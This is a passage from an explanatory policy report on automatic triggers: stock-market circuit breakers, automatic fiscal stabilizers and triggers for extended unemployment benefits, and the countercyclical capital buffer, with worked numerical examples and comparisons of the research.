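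South Korea's experience in 2026 again raises the question of how wide the limits should be. Its thresholds are well apart, but the first, a fall of 8%, was triggered about ten times in a year. Gould (1988), a Treasury official, had warned Congress that narrow limits causing frequent shutdowns would be "self-defeating." An 8% limit is not narrow by historical standards, but it may have been for a market so dependent on a few chipmakers.

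### Why the studies of March 2020 disagree

In 2016, an advisory panel to the SEC suggested raising the first US threshold back to 10%, partly because of what had happened in China. The exchanges' working group revisited the question after the 2020 halts and recommended no change. It found that quoted share prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and that all S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

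The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and that its lows on the four halt days were unrelated to either threshold. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and the second argument is weak because traders could have rushed to sell before a halt regardless of where prices settled afterward.

The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, compared trading before and after the halts in stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports that after trading resumed, returns stabilized, selling pressure eased, and prices reflected information better. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The effects did not differ significantly between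 the two groups of stocks. But Investment Executive reported that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which made trading more expensive.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that experienced an event with the change in a group that did not. Immediately after trading halts ended, volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen the most. The study concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first.

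Kodres, writing for a finance center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw large price falls that accelerated toward the threshold and concluded there was a magnet effect. Chen, also at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

Some of these findings are compatible. Trading can be more expensive for a few minutes after a halt and calmer an hour later. Prices can fall faster even as aggressive orders become rarer, because buyers have withdrawn too. The studies of reopening also cover a different period from the studies of the magnet effect, which examine trading before the halt.

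March 2020 offers very little evidence on that question. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, and they mostly reflected overnight news. The fourth, on March 18, came more than two hours after the index began falling at about 10:45 a.m. In the final minutes before it, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its January level for most groups of stocks, which does not look like a panic. But this was only one day, and traders had already been through three halts.

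Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because a halt fires when conditions are at their worst, and they often improve on their own. Suppose volatility is 10 on some scale when trading stops and 5 fifteen minutes later, but would have fallen to 6 without a halt. The comparison shows an improvement of 5, when the halt's true effect is 1. If volatility would have fallen to 4 without a halt, the halt did harm, but the comparison still shows an improvement of 5.

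The US circuit breaker halts all stocks at once, so researchers cannot compare halted stocks with others that kept trading. They have to use other days or other markets, where the news was different. Sifat and Mohamad found that earlier research on the magnet effect was inconsistent. Much of it concerned individual stocks or futures, and some relied on daily prices, which cannot show what happened in the minutes before a threshold. South Korea's halts should give researchers more useful data, since several came in the middle of the day.

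The evidence for a short first halt is stronger than for any particular threshold. The 2020 halts did no obvious lasting damage, and no study has measured a benefit large enough to show whether a 7% threshold is better than a 10% one.

### Halts for automated trading

The Brady report was written with human traders in mind, who needed time to telephone clients and think. Computers now do most of the trading, and Connault notes that they do not need 15 minutes to run an auction. He still found signs of human decisions during the halt of March 9, 2020, such as the sudden cancellation of many orders at once, but said only traders could judge whether the time was useful.

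The International Monetary Fund recommended in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that regulators and exchanges consider new or modified circuit breakers for rapid price moves caused by AI-driven trading. If many AI systems learn from similar data, they may try to sell at the same moment, and they could also learn to sell ahead of a known threshold faster than people do.

Exchanges could also use much shorter pauses. During the flash crash of 2010, the Chicago futures exchange's system stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall, and share prices began recovering at about the same time. A five-second pause is long enough for trading programs to update their orders and gives investors little reason to rush to sell beforehand. But it is too short for a clearinghouse to collect money or for a person to find out what has happened, so it could supplement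 the longer halts but not replace them.

Regulators could also change the indicator. Chen thinks a trigger based on price alone is "probably not a great idea," because prices sometimes fall sharply for good reasons, and suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. The economist Ananth Madhavan proposed a similar trigger in 1992, tied to trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. Such a trigger might have fired in 2010 but not in 1997. But it would be harder for investors to follow, and firms whose quotes determine the gap could influence it. Winkelmann (2025) describes the trade-off, which is that simple, transparent rules can stop prices from adjusting to real news.

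Any revision to the U.S. circuit breakers is likely to follow the next market-wide halt. Under a rule change before the SEC in 2022, the exchanges must analyze each such halt and send the agency a report with their recommendations.

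## Automatic fiscal stabilizers and triggers for emergency benefits

Governments leave much of their response to a recession to formulas, even though a mistake in emergency benefits can cost far more than a needless trading halt. Income taxes and regular unemployment benefits change with each person's income, whatever is happening in the rest of the economy.

Other formulas change a program's terms for everyone, for example by adding weeks of benefits, when an economy-wide statistic crosses a threshold. Blanchard, in *Fiscal Policy as a Stabilization Tool*, calls programs with such a threshold "quasi-automatic stabilizers".

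Ordinary taxes and benefits have no trigger threshold, so they cannot be triggered by mistake. Someone who loses a job during a boom gets benefits without changing anyone else's, whereas a badly chosen threshold affects everyone in the program at once.

### How much of a lost wage comes back

Suppose an American worker earns $950 a week and pays 20% of it in tax. Most states replace half of a worker's usual wage, up to a maximum, so she would get $475 a week if she lost her job. Benefits are also taxable, here at an assumed rate of 10%. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* gives the same $475 as the average weekly benefit for early 2026.

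| Per week | Working | Receiving benefits | After benefits run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $950 | $0 | $0 |
| Unemployment benefit | $0 | $475 | $0 |
| Tax | $190 | $47.50 | $0 |
| Income after tax | $760 | $427.50 | $0 |
| Share of the lost wage absorbed | – | 65% | 20% |

While she receives benefits, her wages are down by $950 but her after-tax income is down by only $332.50, so the government absorbs 65% of the loss. Benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states. After that, only the tax saving is left, and she has no income unless she qualifies for other help, such as food assistance. In Mississippi, where the maximum benefit was $235 a week in July 2025, the government would absorb only 42% of her loss even while she received benefits.

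Researchers estimate the effect on whole countries by running the same calculation for thousands of households. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) did this for hypothetical job losses in all 27 EU members and found that taxes and benefits absorb about 44% of the lost income, from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium. Taxes and social security contributions account for 70% of the effect on average, but benefits matter more for poorer households. *The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries* (Coady, De Poli and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar EU average of 41.3% for 2019.

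*Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2010) estimated that automatic stabilizers absorb 34% of an unemployment shock in the US and 47% in the EU. If everyone's income fell by the same percentage, the figures were 32% and 38%. The US figure for job losses is far below the 65% in the example partly because many people who lose their jobs do not qualify for benefits or never claim them. GAO cites more recent simulations, using 2016 data, in which stabilizers offset an average of 60% of shocks to household income in 23 developed countries, with the US near the middle. Studies define the shock differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

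*Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget*, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's own budget analyst, separates the part of the deficit caused by the state of the economy from the part caused by new laws and other factors. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, report CBO's estimate that stabilizers added about $1.1 trillion to federal deficits from 2009 to 2012, almost as much as the $1.3 trillion that Congress added through its main stimulus laws. Stabilizers provided another $700 billion from 2013 to 2017, when most policymakers were no longer thinking about stimulus, but only about $450 billion in 2020 and 2021, less than a tenth of what Congress approved.

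Legislators can also offset automatic stabilizers by changing tax and benefit rules. *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization* (Dolls, Fuest and colleagues, 2020) measured the combined effect of stabilizers and such rule changes in the euro area. The share of income shocks they absorbed together fell from 48% in 2008 to 24% in 2011, as governments tightened their budgets while many of their economies were still weak.

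### Extended Benefits

The worker in the example loses the most when her 26 weeks of unemployment benefits run out. In a recession, many people use up their benefits because jobs are scarce. Congress created the Extended Benefits program in 1970 to pay them for longer, with triggers that activate it separately in each state.

The triggers use two indicators. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. The total unemployment rate is the commonly reported rate, which comes from household surveys.

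| Indicator | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks | Can a state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the past two years | 13 | No |
| Insured rate | 6% | None | 13 | Yes |
| Total rate | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the past two years | 13 | Yes |
| Total rate | 8% | Same as above | 20 | Yes |

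The extended benefits program rarely pays anything. According to the Congressional Research Service, no state has had an extended benefit period since April 2022. Unemployment was low for much of that time, but the program also starts late in recessions. National unemployment did not reach 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the recession. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025) points out that the indicators are averages over about three months, which delays the start further.

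States also have a reason to avoid the more sensitive triggers, because they normally pay half the cost of extended benefits. Only ten states used a trigger based on the total unemployment rate before the pandemic, according to Bell, Hedin and colleagues in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*. More states adopted it when the federal government temporarily paid the full cost, but 13 of them wrote their laws so that the trigger would expire with the federal money.

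Because the mandatory trigger compares a state's insured unemployment rate with its rate in earlier years, it can switch off during a long slump even though just as many people are claiming benefits. Suppose the rate is 5.5% in the same weeks of three successive years. In the third year, it is 100% of the average for the previous two, below the required 120%.

A more serious flaw appeared in 2020. Since a 1980 change in the law, the insured unemployment rate has excluded people receiving extended benefits. When many workers used up their regular benefits and moved to an extension, the rate fell as if they had found jobs. In Minnesota it dropped to 4.8%, just below the threshold, and the extra weeks ended that December. The rate would have been 7.4% if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans collected extended benefits in the final week. Bell and colleagues counted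 33 states and territories where the program ended early for this reason. Together these had over 300,000 recipients, although a new federal extension later covered many of them.

When a state's program switches off, payments stop at once, even for someone who has received only two of the 13 weeks of benefits. The program must then stay off for at least 13 weeks. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Donald Beyer introduced in 2025 would remove this waiting period, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025). The bill would also have the federal government pay the full cost, and would provide as many as 52 additional weeks of benefits, depending on which of four levels a state's unemployment had reached (5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% or 8.5%).

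### Congress compared with automatic triggers

Because the permanent program does so little, Congress usually passes a temporary extension in a recession, and has done so nine times (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Economists have long argued that a better trigger would extend benefits more reliably.

In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (2022), Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber tested this with a simulator that generates week-by-week work histories for imaginary people in each state from 1996 to 2019. In any week, a person may have a job, be on temporary layoff, be out of work with or without a right to benefits, or be outside the labor force. People move between these groups at rates that match official statistics. The economists could then count how many people would have run out of regular benefits and how many of them each policy would have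 helped.

They ran 18 policies through the years 2001 to 2015, which include two recessions. The policies combined three choices:

- **An early start.** The national Sahm rule, with its threshold of half a percentage point, would add 0, 26 or 52 weeks of benefits for six months.
- **Tiers.** The simplest version adds 26 weeks when a state's unemployment is above 6.5%. A three-tier version adds 26, 39 or 52 weeks at 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5%. A four-tier version also adds 13 weeks at 5.5%.
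- **A hard or soft landing.** Suppose someone has used 6 of 26 extra weeks when the trigger switches off. With a hard landing she loses the other 20, and with a soft landing she keeps some or all of them.

Before simulating the policies, the economists checked whether the early start should depend on national or state unemployment. They tracked each state's unemployment for six months after a trigger fired. After the national trigger fired, a state's unemployment rose by at least one percentage point in about half of the cases, and it never fell. When they applied the same rule to each state's own figures, unemployment often stayed flat or fell, even if they raised the threshold from half a point to a full point. Some of these false alarms came from errors in early state data that statisticians later corrected. The national trigger also missed few of the sharp rises that the state triggers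 caught, so they used it in their simulations.

They then compared the 18 policies with what Congress had actually done. For each policy they calculated how weak the labor market was, on average, when people received the extra weeks, measured mainly by job vacancies per unemployed person. Congress's improvised extensions did better than the automatic policies. They covered about as many people and cost about as much as the four-tier policy without an early start, or the three-tier policy with 26 early weeks, but more of the money arrived when jobs were scarce. Adding the Sahm rule never improved this score, because it can trigger extra weeks while unemployment is still low.

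However, the score favors late help because vacancies are scarcest well after a recession begins. Any policy that pays early will therefore look badly targeted. A worker whose benefits ended in March 2008 had more jobs to apply for than one whose benefits ended in 2010, but she needed money for food just as much. The simulation also ignores how people change their behavior when benefits last longer. Still, it is good evidence against the common view that Congress always acts too late, at least for this program and these two recessions.

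### Lapses and cliffs

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did not conclude that Congress should keep deciding on emergency benefits case by case. These benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021 because legislators had not agreed on a renewal in time. In January 2014, the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. A 15-year average does not show such interruptions, and a future Congress may not act at all.

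Even a short lapse can do lasting damage, because state benefit offices need time to restart payments. Two pandemic programs expired in December 2020. Congress renewed them within days, but Bell and colleagues report that about 185,000 people in California who had run out of benefits could not claim again until March.

Pandemic benefits also changed abruptly in size. From late March 2020, the federal government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The worker in the earlier example would have received $1,075 a week, more than her old wage of $950. When the supplement ended on July 25, her benefit would have dropped by more than half from one week to the next. President Trump used disaster funds to pay a smaller supplement for up to six weeks. Congress restored the supplement at $300 a week in late December and let it expire in September 2021. GAO reports that the number of households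 without enough to eat began rising steadily the next month, though the lost benefits may not have been the only cause.

Congress had written expiration dates into these laws because it could not know how long the pandemic would last. A formula could have lowered the supplement in steps as unemployment fell. This suggests that a trigger may be more useful for ending emergency help than for starting it. Legislators can see when a recession has become severe, but they have to guess when it will end. By the time the date they set arrives, they may be unable to agree on a new one.

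### Speed, fraud and other trade-offs

GAO concluded that stabilizers work best when they are timely, temporary, targeted and predictable. It broke these principles down into eight factors, such as phasing benefits out gradually and reaching as many eligible people as possible. It also listed 17 options for Congress, though it endorsed only its own Medicaid formula. Three of the options would expand unemployment insurance in a downturn, by covering more people, paying more each week or paying for longer. Others would raise food assistance, send payments through the tax system or cut payroll taxes.

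Targeting and speed can conflict because checking who is eligible delays payments. Early in the pandemic, Congress let self-employed people certify for themselves that they qualified for a new benefit, and the program attracted organized fraud. GAO estimates that fraud across all unemployment programs cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. A program that exists before a crisis is less exposed to fraud because officials have time to prepare their checks.

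In Germany, a company in trouble can cut its workers' hours instead of laying them off, and the government covers 60% of the net income the workers lose, or 67% for those with children. Companies usually get the money within 15 business days, and officials do a full audit afterward. From February to April 2020, German unemployment rose from 3.3% to 3.5%, while American unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8%. Part of this gap exists because the two countries differ in how they classify people with no work to do. Subsidizing existing jobs can keep workers in failing companies, as one study found in Italy.

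Canada's unemployment insurance shows how a triggered program can avoid cutting off benefits abruptly. The program divides the country into 62 regions and recalculates each region's average unemployment rate every month. That rate determines how long benefits last, how large they are and how many hours people must have worked to qualify. A worker keeps the terms that applied in the month she filed her claim even if the local economy then improves, whereas under US Extended Benefits she would lose her remaining weeks.

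### Replacing stimulus bills with a formula

Unemployment insurance is only part of what governments spend in a recession. Dynan and Elmendorf asked what would have happened if a formula had replaced nearly all of the broad stimulus Congress passed in the last two recessions.

Under their formula, the government starts sending payments to households after unemployment has risen by at least half a percentage point in three months. The amount is

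payments = (u − u₀)% of national output,

at a yearly rate, where *u* is the latest unemployment rate available and *u*₀ is the rate before the rise. Payments continue each month until unemployment is below 5%. If unemployment rose from 4% to 7%, the government would pay out 3% of output a year. In 2025, this would have been about $900 billion, or $75 billion a month.

The formula bases the size of the payments on Okun's law, the observation that output falls by about 2% for each extra percentage point of unemployment. If every dollar of payments raised demand by a dollar, the payments would close half of the shortfall in output. The simulation assumes each dollar raises demand by 83 cents, a figure CBO has used for direct payments, and by as little as 49 cents during the lockdowns, when people had fewer ways to spend money.

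The economists subtracted the estimated effects of the laws Congress passed, then added the effects of the automatic payments, month by month. The formula would have triggered payments only twice in the past quarter century, in July 2008 and May 2020.

| | What happened | With automatic payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Recession that began in 2007** | | |
| Total cost of stimulus | $1.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
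| Unemployment, end of 2010 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Core inflation, end of 2010 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| **Pandemic recession** | | |
| Total cost of stimulus | $5.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Unemployment, end of 2021 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Core inflation, end of 2021 | 4.9% | 3.5% |

Core inflation leaves out food and energy prices. Over both recessions, the formula would have cost $4.7 trillion, compared with the $6.4 trillion Congress approved. A version with payments twice as large would have cost $7.7 trillion.

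The gain after 2007 looks modest for the money. The payments would have continued until 2015 and cost an extra $1.5 trillion, but unemployment would have been only about half a percentage point lower at the end of 2009, 2010 and 2011. In the pandemic, inflation would have been lower under the formula, but unemployment would have been 1.3 percentage points higher at the end of 2021, or about two million more people out of work.

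The inflation result also depends heavily on how strongly demand is assumed to raise inflation. In the model, extra demand does not raise inflation while the economy has spare capacity. Once output is more than 1% above its sustainable level, each further 1% adds five percentage points to inflation. Dynan and Elmendorf chose these numbers so that pandemic stimulus would explain about half of the unusual inflation of 2021 and 2022, so a smaller stimulus was bound to produce less inflation. When they made the effect one tenth as strong, the formula lowered inflation at the end of 2021 only from 4.9% to 4.4%. They call their estimates "suggestive rather than conclusive".

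Congress was also faster in 2020 than the formula would have been. It was clear in March that much of the economy was about to close, and legislators acted before the damage appeared in the unemployment figures. Automatic payments would have started in May. A formula that sends money to households could not have fixed the mortgage market in 2008 or paid for public health measures in 2020. It would have helped mostly later, because payments would have continued through the slow recovery after 2009 and shrunk as people went back to work in 2021.

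### Why Congress has not adopted triggers

The way Congress counts costs is one obstacle to automatic triggers. CBO compares a bill with current law, which includes no temporary extensions until Congress passes them. If an automatic extension would cost $100 billion in a recession, and the chance of a recession in the next ten years is 80%, the bill would appear to add $80 billion to spending. But if Congress would have approved the same extension anyway, the true extra cost is zero. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important political barrier to reform, since a bill passed in good times has a visible cost and no immediate benefit.

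One proposal is to compare automatic policies with what Congress has done in the past. By that measure, the three-tier and four-tier versions would be nearly free. But this treats future spending as settled before any legislator has voted for it, which is the main objection to triggers among people who want each Congress to make its own decision.

*Automatic Stimulus* (2022), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, examines how a proposal by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet to extend unemployment benefits automatically would have worked in the last two recessions. After the 2007–2009 recession, federal benefits would have continued in every state for nearly two more years, however low the state's unemployment. In a few states they would still have been available just before the pandemic, when national unemployment was at its lowest since the 1960s. During the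 pandemic they would have continued well past September 2021, mostly in Democratic-leaning states, which had higher unemployment. Nearly all Republican-leaning states had chosen to end the federal payments early. The paper argues that the extra spending would have increased deficits and delayed people's return to work.

This is compatible with the finding that automatic triggers would cost about the same as Congress's own extensions, because the two studies examined different policies. The simulator covered only the length of benefits and stopped in 2015, while the senators' proposal would also have made benefits larger. One provision would have replaced people's full previous earnings during a health emergency. The institute calculated that 1.2 million people would still have been receiving these payments in December 2022, when unemployment was very low but the official emergency was still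 in force. The example is a good argument against tying benefits to a declaration that officials can leave in place, but a weaker one against tying them to unemployment.

Researchers also disagree about how much extending benefits discourages people from working. GAO's earlier review found that more generous benefits in recessions had limited to modest effects on how long people stayed out of work, and could help them find more suitable jobs. Dynan and Elmendorf cite a study that found the larger pandemic benefits slowed people's return to work.

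Another objection is that a trigger based only on unemployment can add to inflation. If an oil shortage raises prices and puts people out of work, the trigger will send out money just when extra spending would push prices up further. Such cases are not rare. Dynan and Elmendorf cite an estimate by Blanchard that changes in demand explain 60% to 80% of the variation in unemployment over two years, which leaves 20% to 40% for other causes.

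They suggest that a trigger could also account for inflation, as the Taylor rule does for interest rates. For example, the formula could reduce payments by half a percent of output for each point of inflation above 2%. With unemployment three points above its starting level and inflation at 6%, the government would then pay out 1% of output instead of 3%. But this would cut help to families facing job losses and higher prices at the same time. A government could avoid some of that harm by reducing general payments but not unemployment benefits, since far fewer people receive those.

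Legislators may also prefer to approve aid by their own vote, because voters are more likely to thank them for a stimulus check they have just approved than for one an earlier Congress arranged. Dynan and Elmendorf reply that politicians also suffer when a recession drags on, and that a trigger would not stop them from approving more aid. They designed their main formula to close only part of the shortfall in output, partly to leave room for such decisions. Their arguments have not yet persuaded Congress. In July 2026, a year after Wyden and Beyer introduced their bill, the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a proposal.

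## The countercyclical capital buffer and guided discretion

Congress has mostly refused to set its recession spending by formula. Bank regulators agreed on a formula for the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010, but made it only advisory.

When regulators release the buffer in a crisis, they lower the amount of capital banks must hold but give them no money. A bank that has taken losses can then keep lending without breaking the rules. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets plus a buffer of 2%, and has exactly 12.5%. If losses reduce its capital to 11%, it is 1.5 percentage points short and may cut its lending to make up the shortfall. If regulators lower the buffer to zero, the same bank is half a percentage point above its requirement.

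Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, explain that a bank that falls short of the buffer can stay open but faces automatic limits on its dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses. The penalty is therefore triggered automatically, although officials choose the capital level below which it applies.

### From a gap of 6 points to €5 billion

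The formula uses the credit-to-GDP gap, or how far the ratio of credit to income is above its trend. Regulators calculate the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If *y*ₜ is the ratio in quarter *t* and *g*ₜ is its trend, the trend is the line that minimizes

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]².

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend follows every movement in the data and there is never a gap. If λ is very large, the trend is a straight line. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but the Basel Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. The calculation for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

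Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, give the formula that turns the gap into a buffer. As a percentage of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is

- 0 if the gap is below 2 percentage points;
- 0.3125 × (gap − 2) if the gap is between 2 and 10 points;
- 2.5 if the gap is above 10 points.

Suppose private credit is 156% of national income and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the formula gives a buffer of 1.25%. Banks with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to hold €5 billion of extra capital. At a gap of 10 points or more, they would have to hold €10 billion.

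Since the buffer rises gradually from zero, a small data error near the threshold does little harm. A gap of 2.1 points gives a buffer of only 0.03%, which regulators would round to zero because they set the buffer in quarter-point steps. But under the Sahm rule, an error of the same size could trigger full payments.

The Basel Committee also addressed competition between countries. A bank's buffer is an average of the rates in the countries where its borrowers are, weighted by how much it lends in each. A foreign bank lending in Sweden therefore faces the Swedish rate on those loans, and Sweden can raise its buffer without giving foreign banks an advantage. This arrangement is compulsory only for rates up to 2.5%. Countries may set higher rates, but none had by late 2024.

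### Why the formula is only advice

The Basel Committee left the final decision to national authorities because the credit-to-GDP gap is a more reliable guide in some countries and periods than in others. For example, credit can keep growing after a crisis has begun, so a regulator who waited for the gap to close might release the buffer too late.

The credit-to-GDP gap is also hard to measure reliably in real time. In a 2011 article, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl compared the US gap as regulators would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gap, and most of them came from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the credit or income figures.

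The estimated trend for a given year can change as later data arrive. Suppose a country's credit-to-GDP ratio climbs from 100% to 150% in ten years. At that point, nobody knows whether 150% is a bubble or a lasting new level. If the ratio stays there, later data will raise the trend estimate for the tenth year and shrink that year's gap. If the ratio falls back to 110%, later data will lower the estimate and widen the gap.

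Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina raised a different objection in 2011. They found that the gap tends to be high when economic growth is low, so a regulator who followed the formula mechanically would often raise the buffer in bad times and lower it in good ones. This is a strong argument against a binding formula, but a weaker one against the Basel Committee's advice, which tells regulators to ignore a high gap in a slump.

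The economist James Hamilton argued in 2018 that the filter can produce cycles that are not in the data, that its results are unreliable at the end of a series, and that its usual settings have little statistical basis. He proposed instead comparing each figure with a forecast based on earlier values in the series.

Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman accepted much of this criticism but replied that a warning signal should be judged by how well it predicts crises. They tested both methods on 41 economies. Hamilton's method did worse than the Basel gap when they fitted it to each country separately. It did slightly better when they fitted it to all countries together, making about one fewer wrong call in ten years. Their reply also answers part of Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism, because a figure that statisticians later revise may still have given a useful warning.

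A large credit boom pulls the trend up, so when credit shrinks afterward, the gap can stay far below zero for years. In Döme and Sigmund's data for the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, the median gap was about −17 percentage points, and the formula gave a buffer of zero more than three quarters of the time. A country in that position could have a substantial new credit boom before the formula gave a buffer above zero.

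### What regulators did with the advice

If regulators followed the formula, the actual buffer would be about one point higher when the formula gave a buffer one point higher. Döme and Sigmund tested this in 29 countries, and their main estimate was a difference of −0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of their alternative models gave a positive effect of only about a tenth of a point.

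Regulators chose an average buffer of 0.30%, compared with 0.16% under the formula, which nearly always gave zero in this period. Discretion therefore produced more capital on average, mainly because a few countries chose high buffers.

Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, also found that the gap was not crucial to decisions, which they call a puzzle. But they found that regulators did act systematically, setting buffers in response to house prices and the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay. Döme and Sigmund disagree, concluding that neither the formula nor the other indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends drive decisions.

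The two studies differ partly in which countries they cover. Herz and Keller studied countries that had raised the buffer at some point, while Döme and Sigmund included those that never had. House prices could therefore influence regulators who are willing to use the buffer but not the rest. Döme and Sigmund's conclusion is also stronger than their results. In their fuller models, countries where household lending grew 10 points faster over two years had buffers about 0.25 to 0.4 points higher.

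They found two better predictors. Buffers were about one point higher in countries that had a policy of keeping some buffer in normal times. This is nearly true by definition, though it shows that these countries did what they announced. Buffers were also about half a point higher where banks do not pay for their own supervision. That could reflect banks' influence over their supervisors, but the group had only seven countries, including Sweden and the Czech Republic, which had high buffers for other reasons.

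Edge and Liang looked at who makes the decision. Many countries have a financial stability committee, which brings together the central bank, bank supervisors and usually the finance ministry. In their sample of 58 countries, the number with a committee grew from 12 before the 2008 crisis to 47 in 2017. They rated only 13 as relatively strong, based on whether the committee had a legal basis, a chair, a voting procedure and some power to act or to make other agencies explain why they had not acted.

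Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, and their decisions responded more to credit growth. But a country whose committee had four or more agencies was less likely to use the buffer than one where a single agency was in charge. When a committee or the finance ministry set the buffer directly, the probability of using it was 45% to 50%, about three times as high as when an existing bank regulator set it.

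The result for finance ministries is surprising, because politicians' involvement might be expected to make unpopular decisions less likely. Edge and Liang suggest that traditional regulators concentrate on individual banks, while a body with a new task has to set up a regular process for judging risk across the whole system. Countries that suffered badly in 2008 might also be more eager to build strong committees and to use the buffer. The results held when Edge and Liang accounted for the severity of past bank losses, but only 14 countries had used the buffer by May 2019, so the results depend heavily on a few cases.

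The Basel rules also require extra capital from the largest and most interconnected banks, and they specify closely how to calculate it. The strength of a country's committee made no difference to this requirement, so the design of institutions seems to matter most when a rule leaves the decision open.

### Would the formula have paid for the last crisis?

Döme and Sigmund also estimate that if European regulators had followed the formula before 2008, banks would have built up €289 billion of extra capital, more than the roughly €240 billion that governments spent supporting financial institutions from 2007 to 2017. If the estimate were right, it would be a powerful argument for making the formula binding.

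The estimate appears to treat some amounts in national currencies as euros. For each country, Döme and Sigmund multiplied bank credit by an estimate of its riskiness and then by the buffer from the formula. Their detailed figures for the end of 2006 add up to €287 billion, of which Hungary accounts for €182 billion. They list Hungarian bank credit as €11.3 trillion, about ten times Italy's. That is impossible for a country of ten million people, but 11.3 trillion Hungarian forints, or about €45 billion, would be a normal amount. The figures for Denmark, Sweden and the Czech Republic seem to contain the same error.

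The table converts all four at exchange rates from the end of 2006.

| | Extra capital as published | Extra capital after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | €182.2 billion | €0.7 billion |
| Denmark | €25.8 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Sweden | €17.5 billion | €1.9 billion |
| Czech Republic | €6.9 billion | €0.3 billion |
| Seven euro countries | €55.1 billion | €55.1 billion |
| Total | €287.5 billion | €61.5 billion |

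The corrected total, which excludes Britain, is about a quarter of what governments spent. The formula would have given Britain a buffer of 1.84%. For that buffer to make up the difference, British banks would have needed almost €10 trillion of risk-weighted assets, more than four times the country's yearly income.

A Europe-wide total also hides which countries' banks would have held the extra capital. The formula would have given Irish banks €4.7 billion, while the Irish state put about €64 billion into them. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the formula would have set a buffer of zero at the end of 2006, less than two years before their governments had to rescue the bank Fortis.

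Even so, the formula gave a useful warning. Spain, Ireland, Greece and Portugal were at the 2.5% maximum from the start of 2004, and the United States reached it by the end of 2006. Australia, India and South Africa were also at the maximum, although no large bank failed there. The formula's main weakness was that the buffer it called for was too small. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites a Bank of England estimate that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. A regulator following the formula exactly would have required about half the lower figure.

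### The American buffer stays at zero

The Federal Reserve has never set its buffer above zero. In the years before the pandemic, the formula would have set it at zero too, because the American credit-to-GDP gap was negative. Some officials still wanted to raise the buffer. In March 2019, Lael Brainard, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, voted against leaving it at zero. She had argued that large banks could build up capital cheaply while profits were high, and that regulators could then release it in a downturn.

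Randal Quarles, the Board's vice chair for supervision, defended the decision later that month. He argued that the largest American banks already had to hold enough capital at all times to cover a normal level of risk, so the United States had the protection that other countries got from a buffer. Large banks also undergo regular stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates their losses in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to set part of their capital requirement.

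Quarles's argument is reasonable if the only goal is for banks to survive. But a permanent requirement does not solve the problem of keeping them lending, since regulators cannot release it by a simple vote. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve had no buffer to lower and temporarily relaxed a different capital rule, the leverage ratio.

The American arrangement also fits Edge and Liang's findings. An existing bank regulator sets the buffer, and the country's financial stability committee, which has ten voting members, cannot set it. The 12-month limit on any increase also works against the buffer.

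### March 2020

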